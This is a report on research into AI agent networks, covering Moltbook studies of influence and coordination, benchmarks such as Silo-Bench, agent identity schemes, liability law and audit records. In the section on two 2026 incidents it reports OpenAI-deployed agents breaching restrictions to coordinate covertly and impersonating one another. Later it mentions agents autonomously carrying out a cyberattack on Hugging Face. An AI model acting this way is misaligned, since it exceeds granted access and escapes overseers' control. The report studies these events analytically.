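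Finally, the researchers tested whether commenting on a post affected what an agent wrote afterwards. They compared the agent's posts before and after the comment, using 20 posts on each side in their example. On average, the agent's posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on, and the results were much the same for posts chosen at random from the same day.

The three results agree, but they don't show that agents can't learn from one another. The study covers only 12 days, and the third test includes only agents that posted a lot in that time. Votes also carried little information, since more than half of posts never received an upvote. And until March, the checklist that agents followed didn't tell them to look at the responses to their own posts, so they may not have read the feedback they needed in order to adapt.

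Li and colleagues also published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to name the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. The researchers conclude that the community has no shared memory of who matters. This test is weaker evidence than the others, because posts from unknown accounts tended to get no response regardless of topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a response.

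Studies seem to conflict on whether the network had leaders, but they used different measures. Price and colleagues added up votes over the whole period and found that the first quarter of accounts to arrive got a median of 21 upvotes, compared with 1 for the last quarter, though early accounts had more time to collect votes. Li and colleagues recalculated each agent's influence every day from who commented on whom and found no lasting influencers. Both findings can hold, because attention can be very unequal every day without going to the same agents each time.

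De Marzo and colleagues argue that agents do follow the majority and favour content that is already popular. This is compatible with the tests of influence, because a feed that ranks posts by votes puts popular ones at the top, and an agent can comment on the top post without changing what it writes about later. A forum without a common task can't show whether agents can work together on a problem when someone gives them one.

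### How far the instructions explain the behaviour

Every agent that used the standard checklist followed the same file, so researchers can test the file's effect by comparing what agents did before and after it changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and compared activity before and after six changes.

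Strict limits had the clearest effect on agents' behavior. On 8 February, Moltbook restricted new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Advice had much less effect. The instructions had long recommended upvoting good content, but voting wasn't a step in the checklist, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

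The distribution of topics also seems to come partly from the files. m/general, the only community that appeared in the instructions' code examples, held 63.4% of all posts. This helps explain why profiles were a poor guide to behaviour, with 97.9% of agents never posting in a community that matched the interests in their own description. A buyer that searched Moltbook profiles for an expert in bicycle parts would have learned very little about what the agents discussed.

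These are comparisons over time, without a control group, and some of the changes overlap. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, which the researchers attribute to the new rule. But posting had surged from about 12,200 a day to 31,600 after another change on 25 February. The fall may partly have been the end of that surge, and daily posts were still higher than before 25 February.

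The March rewrite also made replying to responses on their own posts the agents' first priority. In the first four days of data, authors took part in 12.7% of their threads, compared with 13.1% before. Participation should have risen if missing instructions were the main reason authors ignored their threads. But four days may be too short for a fair test, particularly if many agents had already stopped checking in, and the sample ends on 9 March, the day before Meta bought the site.

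## Does a shared network help agents coordinate?

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another to reach a result that depends on all of them. For example, the workshop's purchasing agent and the Keller Cables agent coordinate if they agree on a length, price and delivery date for 400 brake cables and both keep to the agreement. Posting opinions about brake cables on the same forum is not coordination, even if a hundred agents do it.

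The workshop would be satisfied with a sale, but researchers often look for something more ambitious: a group that solves problems better than any of its members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, call this collective intelligence. Let fᵢ(x) be the result that agent *i* gets when it works alone on task *x*, and let g be the result of the whole group under some way of interacting, I. The group shows collective intelligence if

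g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

To pass this test, a group has to score higher than its best member would alone. Ten agents that each score 60% alone and 70% together would pass, but they would fail if one of them could have scored 75% alone.

### Exam questions on Moltbook

Li and colleagues applied this test to Moltbook and published the results in April 2026. Their "probing agents" looked like ordinary users of the site but posted tasks with known answers. The probing agents supplied facts that a task needed but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, so any cooperation had to come from the other agents.

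The tasks came in three levels:

- Joint reasoning: 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects.
- Combining information: 103 school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread over comments from different agents. For example, a post might ask for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the games per year and the points per game.
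- Basic interaction: 50 posts that started a counting sequence. An agent only had to read the latest number and post the next one.

| Task | Posts | Posts that other agents ignored | What the rest produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 threads that reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 12 attempts, 11 of them correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 17 comments, 6 of which continued the sequence |

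Three of 2,158 threads were correct, a joint accuracy of 0.14%. Answering the same questions alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Many OpenClaw agents ran on these two models in spring 2026. The scores are weak evidence of how later models would do, alone or together.

The 0.14% is so low mostly because only 35 of the exam questions received any comment. On those 35, the threads reached three correct answers, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven. The group still lost to both models, but by two and four questions rather than by a factor of 50 or 100. However, its best member may have been better than either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 15 of the 35 correctly in another part of the study, although nobody knows whether any of the agents on the site used it.

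Most comments contributed nothing to a solution. The researchers had a language model grade 111 of them, and it rated 76.5% as superficial or irrelevant and 3.6% as correct reasoning. To test whether the discussions could help others, the researchers removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models along with the questions. Three models did better with the comments than without them, one did the same and five did worse, by one to four questions each. Chance could explain much of this, since GPT-5.2 without any help got five of the 35 questions right in one run and three in another.

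Agents ignored the exam questions far more than ordinary posts. The counting posts drew comments about as often as other posts on the site. In the week after Zerhoudi and colleagues saw the check-in interval change, 32.0% of those other posts had a comment. The exam questions may have been too hard, or thousands of similar posts may have looked like spam. Either way, the study is much better evidence that agents on Moltbook didn't respond to one another than that they couldn't reason together. When agents did attempt the arithmetic problems, they nearly always combined the facts correctly.

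### Cooperation that nobody assigned

Agents might cooperate better on problems they choose themselves. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched for such cases in an archive of Moltbook's first three weeks, which covers 90,704 active agents. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads, about one in 366, met their criteria: at least three agents, five comments, one technical keyword and a duration of 30 minutes.

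Yee and Koh then gave each thread a quality score between 0 and 1:

| Component | Maximum |
|---|---|
| The thread contains code | 0.30 |
| Comment quality, judged by tone and length | 0.30 |
| The code includes tests | 0.20 |
| The code is valid Python | 0.20 |

A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success, and 11 of the 164 group threads (6.7%) reached it. The group threads also scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, a large difference, than threads of similar length from the same community in which only one agent took part. Each group thread was compared with up to five of these.

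Agents didn't necessarily solve 6.7% of the problems they worked on together. A thread that solved a problem in plain English could score at most 0.30 and would count as a failure, while one with valid Python code that did nothing useful would score at least 0.50 and count as a success. The comparison with single agents is also weak because, as Yee and Koh point out, a problem that attracts several agents for half an hour is probably harder than one that a single agent writes about. The small number of qualifying threads is more informative than the success rate because it doesn't depend on the scoring.

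Yee and Koh traced 10,323 cases in the archive in which agents repeated a phrase that another agent had used earlier. They classified 97% as memes or other text, 317 as skills and only six as changes in behaviour. These categories are rough, since they depend on the community where the phrase first appeared, but they are consistent with wording spreading more easily between agents than ways of working.

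### When no agent has all the data

On Moltbook, agents could ignore one another without consequence. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead divided the data for each task among several agents, so they had to communicate to find the answer.

The 30 tasks in Silo-Bench fall into three levels, based on how widely agents need to share data. At the first level, one agent can collect everyone's results. For example, if ten agents each know the stock of a different warehouse, nine can each send one number to the tenth to find out which warehouse has the most brake cables. At the second level, agents mainly need data from their neighbours. The third requires exchanges across the whole group. To rank every item in all ten warehouses, for instance, nearly every agent has to exchange data with every other.

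The researchers ran each task with teams of 2 to 100 agents that communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. They tested three open-weight models this way, for a total of 1,620 runs. The share of agents that submitted the correct answer averaged 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, to separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the tasks. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent first and the team second. The single agent's scores fall too as team size increases, because larger teams are given more data.

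| Team size | One collector | Neighbours | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 13.3% / 5.0% | 10.0% / 0.0% |

Dividing the hardest tasks between just two agents halved the success rate. The agents usually organised themselves sensibly. In one task with 20 agents, nearly all of them sent their numbers to Agent 0, which was the most efficient arrangement. They then made mistakes when combining the information.

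Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs and found three common kinds of failure, which often occurred together. In 37.2% of the runs, agents answered too early. One agent submitted 208 after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9%, the agents' final answers disagreed. One team of 100 submitted 12 different answers. In 28.6%, an agent had all the data but made a mistake in the calculation.

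These agents had no identity problem, because the software delivered messages reliably between numbered agents and none of them had a reason to lie. Signing every message would not have stopped an agent from answering too early or making addition errors.

The comparison with a single agent is somewhat unfair to teams, because in business one agent often can't have all the data. For example, Keller Cables won't show the workshop its competitors' stock lists. The experiment also used open-weight models from 2025, and every team used copies of the same model. Stronger or more varied teams might do better, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that agents will coordinate once they can find and recognise one another.

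### A small community with keys and assigned work

pcell.si is a platform that combines cryptographic identities with organised work. The main source of information about it is its developer, who describes it under the username Gravitational-Beam-Emitter, in *From Solo Tools to Agent Societies*. Agents publish claims and comment on those of others, and they sign each comment.

The platform creates a reviewing task whenever an agent is less than 80% confident in a correction or a check, so review doesn't depend on agents taking an interest in one another's work. Every two minutes, it matches open tasks with agents that have declared suitable skills. The platform automatically accepts a comment when at least two trusted agents vote that it is helpful. Agents earn points for good contributions and for voting.

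According to Gravitational-Beam-Emitter, 545 agents have made 6,377 claims and carried out 17,126 reviews, or about 2.7 reviews per claim. *AI代理2026社交網絡* (張, 2026), an October news article from Taiwan, gives smaller figures: 135 active agents, 3,157 claims, 7,502 checks and 15 contracts between agents. The figures may differ because the sources got them at different times. 張 concludes that fairly simple protocols are enough to get agents working together meaningfully.

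That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because these figures only measure activity. Neither source reports how many of the claims were true, how often a review caught an error, or whether a single agent could have produced the same claims with fewer resources, and neither compares the site with a version without signatures. Signatures aren't needed to explain the high number of reviews, because the platform assigns the work. Assigning tasks does seem to avoid the problem in the Superminds Test, where most posts got no replies, but a forum could assign tasks to ordinary accounts.

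### Two groups that organised themselves

In two incidents in 2026, large numbers of agents coordinated without anyone telling them to. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a case study published in September, compares the incidents with how people organise themselves in disasters. Simon works at Microsoft Security and relied on published accounts, including an investigation of the second incident by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

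OpenAI had deployed the agents for unrelated tasks and given them no approved way to contact one another, so they breached their restrictions by organising themselves. In the first incident, they used more than 3,700 self-chosen names, though a single agent could use several. In the second, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents chose informative names. One in the second incident, for example, picked a name that distinguished its lineage from its predecessor's. But nobody checked these names, and any agent could write under any of them. One agent recorded that it had "accidentally impersonated" another and triggered an unwanted response.

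About 19 of the roughly 1,200 agents then posted public keys next to their names, and they signed several hundred of the roughly 70,000 messages. Other agents verified some of these signatures, but not consistently.

Delegation went much further, with one agent taking over the group founder's work and going on to direct hundreds of others. It issued a large share of the assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to other agents. The arrangement was fragile. Agents often followed shared conventions, but sometimes they came into conflict or overwrote one another's work, and some refused to take part.

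The investigators judged that the group in the second incident had reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. If so, the group met the criterion that the agents on Moltbook had failed to meet. But the investigators made this judgment after the event, and nobody ran a single agent under the same conditions for comparison. Simon also notes that most of the transcripts are not public and that the investigators, who relied on automated tools, warned that they might have overstated the amount of coordination.

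Verified identity can't explain how the coordination began. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages under unverified names. Signatures came later, in response to the risk of impersonation. According to Simon, the record doesn't show whether the agents coordinated better once some of them could check who was writing.

The agents also organised much of their effort around the false belief that an automated scorer would read the records of their work to decide whether they had solved their task legitimately. The scorer existed but made no such check. One agent stated the idea after reading a document, another agreed, and from then on agents passed it along as fact.

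Signatures could not have corrected this mistake, because they confirm who made a statement, not whether it is true. Suppose five supplier agents each send the workshop a signed message that brake cables will be scarce next month. If all five read this on the same web page, the workshop has only one source, even though it can verify five signatures. Simon suggests that signatures might even help a false belief spread, because agents may be more willing to accept a claim when they know who made it.

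### Why did some groups coordinate and others not?

Simon suggests that the main difference was a shared task with something at stake. Agents on Moltbook had nothing to accomplish together, and an agent that answered an exam question there gained nothing by it. The agents in the two incidents faced a hard task, and help from others could improve their chances. This explanation fits the cases well, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. OpenAI, for instance, has proposed that the behaviour grew out of training in which its models worked with other models. A shared task may be necessary, but it isn't enough, since the agents in Silo-Bench had one and still failed most of the time.

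Simon also cites Zerhoudi and colleagues for the view that Moltbook's conversations become less hollow when the agents' instructions change. Their data only partly supports this. Strict limits on posting changed what agents did, but the instruction to reply more had no clear effect.

Lack of attention is the best explanation for the failures on Moltbook. The agents could easily have solved the arithmetic problems, but over 90% went unanswered. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the median agent wrote four posts or comments, while the three busiest together wrote about 2.2 million, more than a quarter of everything on the site. An agent that checks a feed this busy every half hour will miss most requests for help. This is less of a problem for the workshop, which can write directly to a supplier that wants its business. Lack of attention also doesn't explain the results in Silo-Bench, where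 agents received their messages at every round.

Memory probably helped the agents coordinate in the incidents. An agent forgets what it has read when its run ends, unless something outside it keeps a record. Simon suggests that the agents' shared messages provided that record, so later agents could build on earlier agents' work. Moltbook also stores old posts, but Li and colleagues, in their earlier study of influence on the site, found no sign that agents shared a memory of who mattered there. Measuring the effect of a shared record would require comparing groups with and without one, which nobody did in these cases.

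Another possible obstacle is the shape of the network. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* that Moltbook lacked real group interaction. They treated the author of a post and everyone who commented on it as a group, and scored how equally the members took part, from 0 to 1. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for face-to-face contacts among 403 people at an event. Nearly all the groups on Moltbook had three or more members, but typically one agent attracted comments from others that were not connected to each other.

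Lu and colleagues combine four measurements into a single number, which is meant to show how well a network allows groups to reinforce a new habit:

Φ = c × (1 + αJ) × (1 + CV²) × HIS

Here *c* measures how often two of an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, *J* is the overlap between groups, CV measures how unevenly contacts are distributed, and HIS is the score for equal participation. The constant α, which sets the weight of the overlap, is 2. Φ is 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the event. In the model, a habit can take hold suddenly across a whole network only if Φ is above a threshold, which lies between these two values.

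This result depends on the values the researchers chose for the model's free parameters. The event had a clearly higher Φ than Moltbook in all 500 variations they tried, but only 31% of the variations reproduced the finding that the event could support a sudden shift and Moltbook could not.

They also ran 1,040 simulations with simple programmed agents, which interacted either in pairs or in groups of three or five. When 5% of the agents started with a new habit, it spread to about 91% of them in pairs, but to only 1.6% in groups of three and 0.3% in groups of five. The larger groups followed the majority, so a small minority could rarely win them over. When 15% started with the habit, it spread to 96.6% of agents in groups of three. The simulations show that the shape of a network can matter a great deal, but not that more group discussion would have helped Moltbook, since pairs spread the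 habit far more widely than groups when few agents started with it.

Finally, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 language models and found that the structure of the network hardly differed between them. That was almost bound to happen, because the researchers had decided who would talk to whom. The agents' behavior, however, varied widely between models. Almost no agents adopted the new habit when they ran on GLM-5, and almost all did when they ran on GPT-5.4.

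The choice of model also mattered in Silo-Bench, where the best of the three had more than four times the success rate of the worst. Stronger models may well make fewer calculation errors and wait for enough information before answering. But they won't necessarily pay attention to strangers on a forum, since many agents on Moltbook already ran on models that could have solved the arithmetic problems. The Moltbook archive doesn't record which model each agent used, so Yee and Koh could not separate the effect of the models from that of the site.

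### How to isolate the effect of identity

None of these cases shows what a persistent identity adds. Agents on Moltbook had lasting accounts but rarely cooperated, while agents in the second incident cooperated before they could verify anyone's name. Agents on pcell.si got signatures at the same time as assigned tasks, points and voting, so the effect of signatures can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

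Lu and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence. They found that groups on Moltbook were no more equal after accounting for the 35.2% of profiled agents with verified X accounts. But a verified account links an agent to an owner, and doesn't give other agents a better way to recognise it or a reason to remember it.

A proper experiment would keep the models, instructions, tasks and network the same and change only what agents can know about who is writing. Suppose that ten purchasing agents and ten supplier agents trade parts over 20 rounds, and that some of the suppliers often fail to deliver. Researchers could run the market in three versions:

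1. Every agent gets a new random name in each round.
2. Every agent keeps its name, but others can write under it.
3. Every agent keeps its name and signs its messages, and the software rejects any message with a wrong signature.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show the value of a lasting name, and comparing versions 2 and 3 would show the value of being able to verify it. The researchers should run each version with and without memory of earlier rounds, and with and without an impostor, which makes 12 combinations. They could then compare the number of completed orders, the cost of the messages and the money lost to the impostor.

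Lasting names should help mainly when agents remember earlier rounds, and signatures should help mainly when there is an impostor. If signatures improved trade even without an impostor, the agents might be treating a signature as a sign of honesty, which would be concerning. Giving all the agents a false rumour in some runs could also show whether signatures make it spread faster.

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, but several have used parts of the design. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), language models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. In one version they see each player's contribution, and in the other they see only the group's average. This affects whether an agent can tell which player did what, but not whether it can verify who that player is.

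*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) shows how to remove one feature from a working team. The researchers deleted the instructions that gave each agent a role, such as planner or executor, and kept the agents, their order and their budget the same. Without roles, the share of first rounds in which every agent simply gave its own answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85%, but the team's first answer had been no better with roles than without them. The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing, because the new instructions asked every agent for its current best answer, which would itself encourage them all to give one.

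*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the closest test of identity, gives some reason for caution. Agents played coordination games in which they all had the same goal. When the researchers told them which model family they and the others belonged to, the agents split into factions along those lines. Groups with labels took longer to decide, used more text and succeeded less often, and no factions appeared in any experiment without visible labels. The researchers also shuffled the labels while leaving the models unchanged, to separate the effect of the label from that of the model.

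This experiment labeled agents by model family, which many agents share, so it doesn't test names that each belong to one agent. It is still relevant to what a public profile should contain. Ramil and colleagues propose a four-layer identity that includes the agent's model version, which would reveal much the same information as the labels. An experiment on persistent names should therefore hide each agent's model from the others, or the harm from revealing it could cancel out any benefit from the name.

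## Who is behind an account, and who answers for what it does?

Suppose an account called KellerCables posts on a public forum that a competitor's brake cables snap in cold weather. The claim is false, and the competitor loses orders because of it. The competitor will want to know which agent wrote the post, whether a person told it to, and who has to pay for the damage.

Each question needs different evidence. A signature or the forum's logs can show which agent wrote the post, as long as nobody has stolen its key. But they can't show whether a person was involved, because an agent signs a post the same way whether it composed the text itself or its owner dictated it. Who pays is a legal matter, and Keller Cables may be liable whether or not a person was involved.

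### Were humans behind the posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook became famous in its first week for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Such posts would be much more remarkable if the agents wrote them unprompted than if their owners asked for them. Li and colleagues, in their study of whether agents influence one another, assumed that every participant was an AI agent with no human involved. But the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, looked at about 47,000 early posts and called the question of human involvement "fundamentally ambiguous".

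A different Li tried to answer it from the timing of posts. As Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, explains, OpenClaw agents check Moltbook at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should also post fairly regularly. An owner who tells an agent to post does so whenever it suits them, perhaps four times in one evening and then not until the next day. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), as follows:

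1. List the times of an account's posts. Leave out comments, since an agent may comment at any time in reaction to something.
2. Calculate the gaps between consecutive posts, ignoring gaps of less than a second, which are probably duplicates.
3. Calculate the mean gap and the standard deviation, which measures how far the gaps typically are from the mean.
4. Divide the standard deviation by the mean.

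The last step makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day. Here are two invented accounts that each posted six times in 20 hours:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 15 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Squared differences from the mean | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 9, 9, 4, 9, 121 |
| Standard deviation | √(2/5) = 0.63 | √(152/5) = 5.51 |
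| CoV | 0.16 | 1.38 |

Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. A would therefore be autonomous and B human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over two weeks, up to 10 February 2026. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that the method requires, so it could not classify the other 82%. Of the accounts it could classify, 15.3% were labelled autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear.

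### How reliable is the timing test?

Agents don't post every time they check in, but this alone wouldn't make an autonomous agent look human. If an agent posts at each check-in with probability *p*, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its check-ins would score about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them about 0.95, both of which would count as unclear. A score above 1.0 therefore needs another explanation, though not necessarily a human.

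Moltbook itself made the timing of accounts' activity irregular in two ways. First, it shut down after the exposed database came to light. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An account with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.5. Second, the check-in interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An account with six four-hour gaps followed by 24 half-hour gaps has a CoV of 1.17. The method would class both accounts as human-influenced, even if they had followed their timers perfectly. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't describe correcting for the shutdown or the new interval.

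Li also checked whether the timing agreed with other signs of human involvement, including promotional language, phrases suggesting that the agent had completed an assigned task, and the follower counts of owners' X accounts. Neither the content of posts nor the type of owner was clearly related to timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li suggests that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement, which is possible, but they don't confirm the timing test.

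The main evidence for the test therefore comes from the shutdown. Moltbook had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

There are several problems with this:

- Elsewhere, the paper states the opposite, that agents on timers resumed before human operators did. It bases this on a rise in the autonomous share to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February.
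- The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that the paper reports for the whole sample.
- Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap, which could by itself make its timing irregular.

Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

The test would also be easy to fool. Li argues that keeping up a four-hour rhythm by hand would take too much effort, but an owner could write a day's posts in advance and have a script publish them every four hours. An agent with random delays built in would look human.

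It is also unclear what counts as human direction. Suppose an owner writes a personality file telling an agent to preach a religion about crabs and leaves the agent running for a month. The agent's timing would be regular, but the religion would have been the owner's idea.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. For each, Li searched for keywords to find the first post, looked at its author's timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

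| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Posts about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
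| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the six accounts that started the themes had posted enough to classify, and only 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous. Four classified accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

The decline of some themes after the shutdown is also weak evidence that humans were behind them. Li counted a theme as probably human if it became less than half as common, reasoning that human effort had sustained it. But posts about "my human" fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. Other themes could have declined for similar reasons, or because the novelty had worn off.

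More direct evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to Li, Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Humans were therefore behind at least some of the famous examples, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

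### Why a reverse CAPTCHA doesn't settle it

People can also post on Moltbook without an agent, as a reporter for Wired magazine did. Moltbook's API accepts requests with a valid key and can't distinguish text written by a program from text written by a person.

One possible defence is a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a language model can solve in a second or two but a person can't solve in time. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bicycle, are easy for people and hard for programs.

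The reporter could get past such a test by having a chatbot solve the puzzle and then posting whatever they liked. A correct answer therefore shows only that someone used an AI to solve the puzzle. A stricter test could require the AI to write the post as well, but the reporter could still tell it what to write.

It may not matter much to the competitor of Keller Cables whether the sales manager dictated the false claim or the agent made it up. Either way, the competitor needs to find Keller Cables and hold it to account.

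### Who is legally responsible?

Most legal experts expect existing law to cope with agents, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (GLEIF, 2026). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies and other organisations, says an organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for it, however much freedom the agent has. It cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who argues that agents' autonomy has so far created only a small gap in responsibility, at least in criminal law, and that contracts should normally settle what an agent had the authority to do.

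However, GLEIF also cites lawyers who expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service, which tend to move as much responsibility as possible onto users. If the workshop's purchasing agent ordered 4,000 cables instead of 400, the workshop might have to pay for them and have little claim against the company that made the agent. Some legal systems set minimum standards, especially to protect consumers.

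Some politicians want an agent to be able to answer for its own actions. Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposed type of company, the "A-corp", that humans would create and own but only agents would run. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has put forward a bill along these lines, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Others could then sue the company for breach of contract, which might make them more willing to deal with it. Hadfield and colleagues doubt this is necessary, since the law can already hold people and companies responsible for what their agents do. They also warn that owners could use such a company to escape liability. If an A-corp took the workshop's €520 and had no assets, the workshop could win its case and still get nothing back.

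The more immediate problem is proving who is behind an agent. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, argues that the law on liability is mostly mature but that businesses have no practical way to show which organisation an agent acts for, what authority it has and where that authority ends. Kech is chief executive of GLEIF, which would supply part of the solution, but the problem is real, because a court can't order an agent's owner to pay if nobody can find the owner.

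### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield and colleagues' August 2026 proposal would use pairwise pseudonymous identifiers to let others find the owner without revealing the owner's name in every transaction. A pseudonymous identifier works much like a licence plate, which means little to most people but can be traced to the car's owner if there is an accident. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty gets a different identifier, so two suppliers couldn't tell from their records that they had dealt with the same buyer.

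To get an identifier, an agent would register with an independent registry, which would link the agent to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued. The registry could also hold a profile listing the agent's models, test results, principal and permissions, and who approved those permissions.

Suppose the workshop wants to buy cables from a seller's agent it found in a directory. The transaction might go like this:

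1. Before it offers anything for sale, the seller registers its agent. The registry checks who the seller is, stores the name and issues an identifier for dealings with the workshop.
2. The seller's agent asks for €520 in advance. The purchasing agent asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may take payments. The registry confirms both but doesn't name the seller. For a €15 order, the purchasing agent might skip these checks, and for €50,000 it might insist on the name.
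3. The workshop pays. Friday comes without any cables, and the seller's agent stops responding.
4. The workshop takes the signed offer and the payment record to court. The court orders the neutral third party that holds the seller's name in escrow to release it.
5. The workshop sues the seller for its €520.

The last two steps may cost more than €520, so for small losses the threat of being traced might matter more than a lawsuit. The outcome also depends on how well the registry checked the seller at the start. If it accepted a stolen passport or a company with no assets, the workshop would go to court and find nobody who could pay.

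Escrow is optional in the proposal, and without it a registry might reveal an owner to anyone with a plausible complaint. Hadfield and colleagues don't say who would pay for the registries or how much evidence of harm a request would need.

The proposal's main example of harm is a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI without an ID system. The proposal is aimed at harder cases, such as an attacker who covers their tracks or an AI that has no human principal and runs on poorly monitored computers, but agents in those cases are also the least likely to have registered.

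### Credentials for companies

Businesses often want the opposite of a pseudonym. Keller Cables would like buyers to know that its agent really works for Keller Cables. GLEIF's answer builds on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that Kech reports more than 3.4 million organisations already have. A newer version, the verifiable LEI, adds credentials that a computer can check. For Keller Cables, the chain of credentials would have three links:

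1. The company holds a credential that confirms its legal identity.
2. Its finance director holds a credential that confirms their role in the company.
3. The finance director issues a credential to the agent, stating what it may do, with whom, up to what amount and until when.

A payment provider would check this chain much as the workshop's payment service checked the grants behind the €520 payment. The agent wouldn't need the company's banking passwords because the provider would keep the payment details. If something went wrong, the chain would lead to a named person in a verified company.

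This goes further than the key pairs and hardware checks that many agent identity schemes rely on. Kech points out that a hardware key can prove a particular agent is running on a particular device, but not that it represents, say, a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

The third credential, however, is still only a proposal. GLEIF has not yet defined its exact format, and payment providers have no standard way to receive and check the chain. It is also undecided whether an agent could pass its permission on to a sub-agent. Even a complete chain wouldn't show that the agent still runs on the software the finance director approved, a problem GLEIF lists for further research.

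The system suits companies better than individuals. LEIs identify organisations, so someone whose personal agent books a holiday would need another kind of ID. A workshop with three employees may not have an LEI either. Companies that want to be recognised could therefore use GLEIF's credentials, while people who want privacy could use the pseudonymous registry.

### Tracing a mistake through several agents

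Knowing who owns each agent doesn't show which one made a mistake. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and has no way to tell which of the three agents is to blame.

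Under their design, each participant would keep its own records, all marked with the same trace number. There are four types:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved.
- Delegation records show what authority one agent passed to another, and with what limits.
- Action records show what happened at the point where a request took effect, such as the airline's booking system.
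- Authorisation records show how permissions changed along the way, for example when the user approved a higher price.

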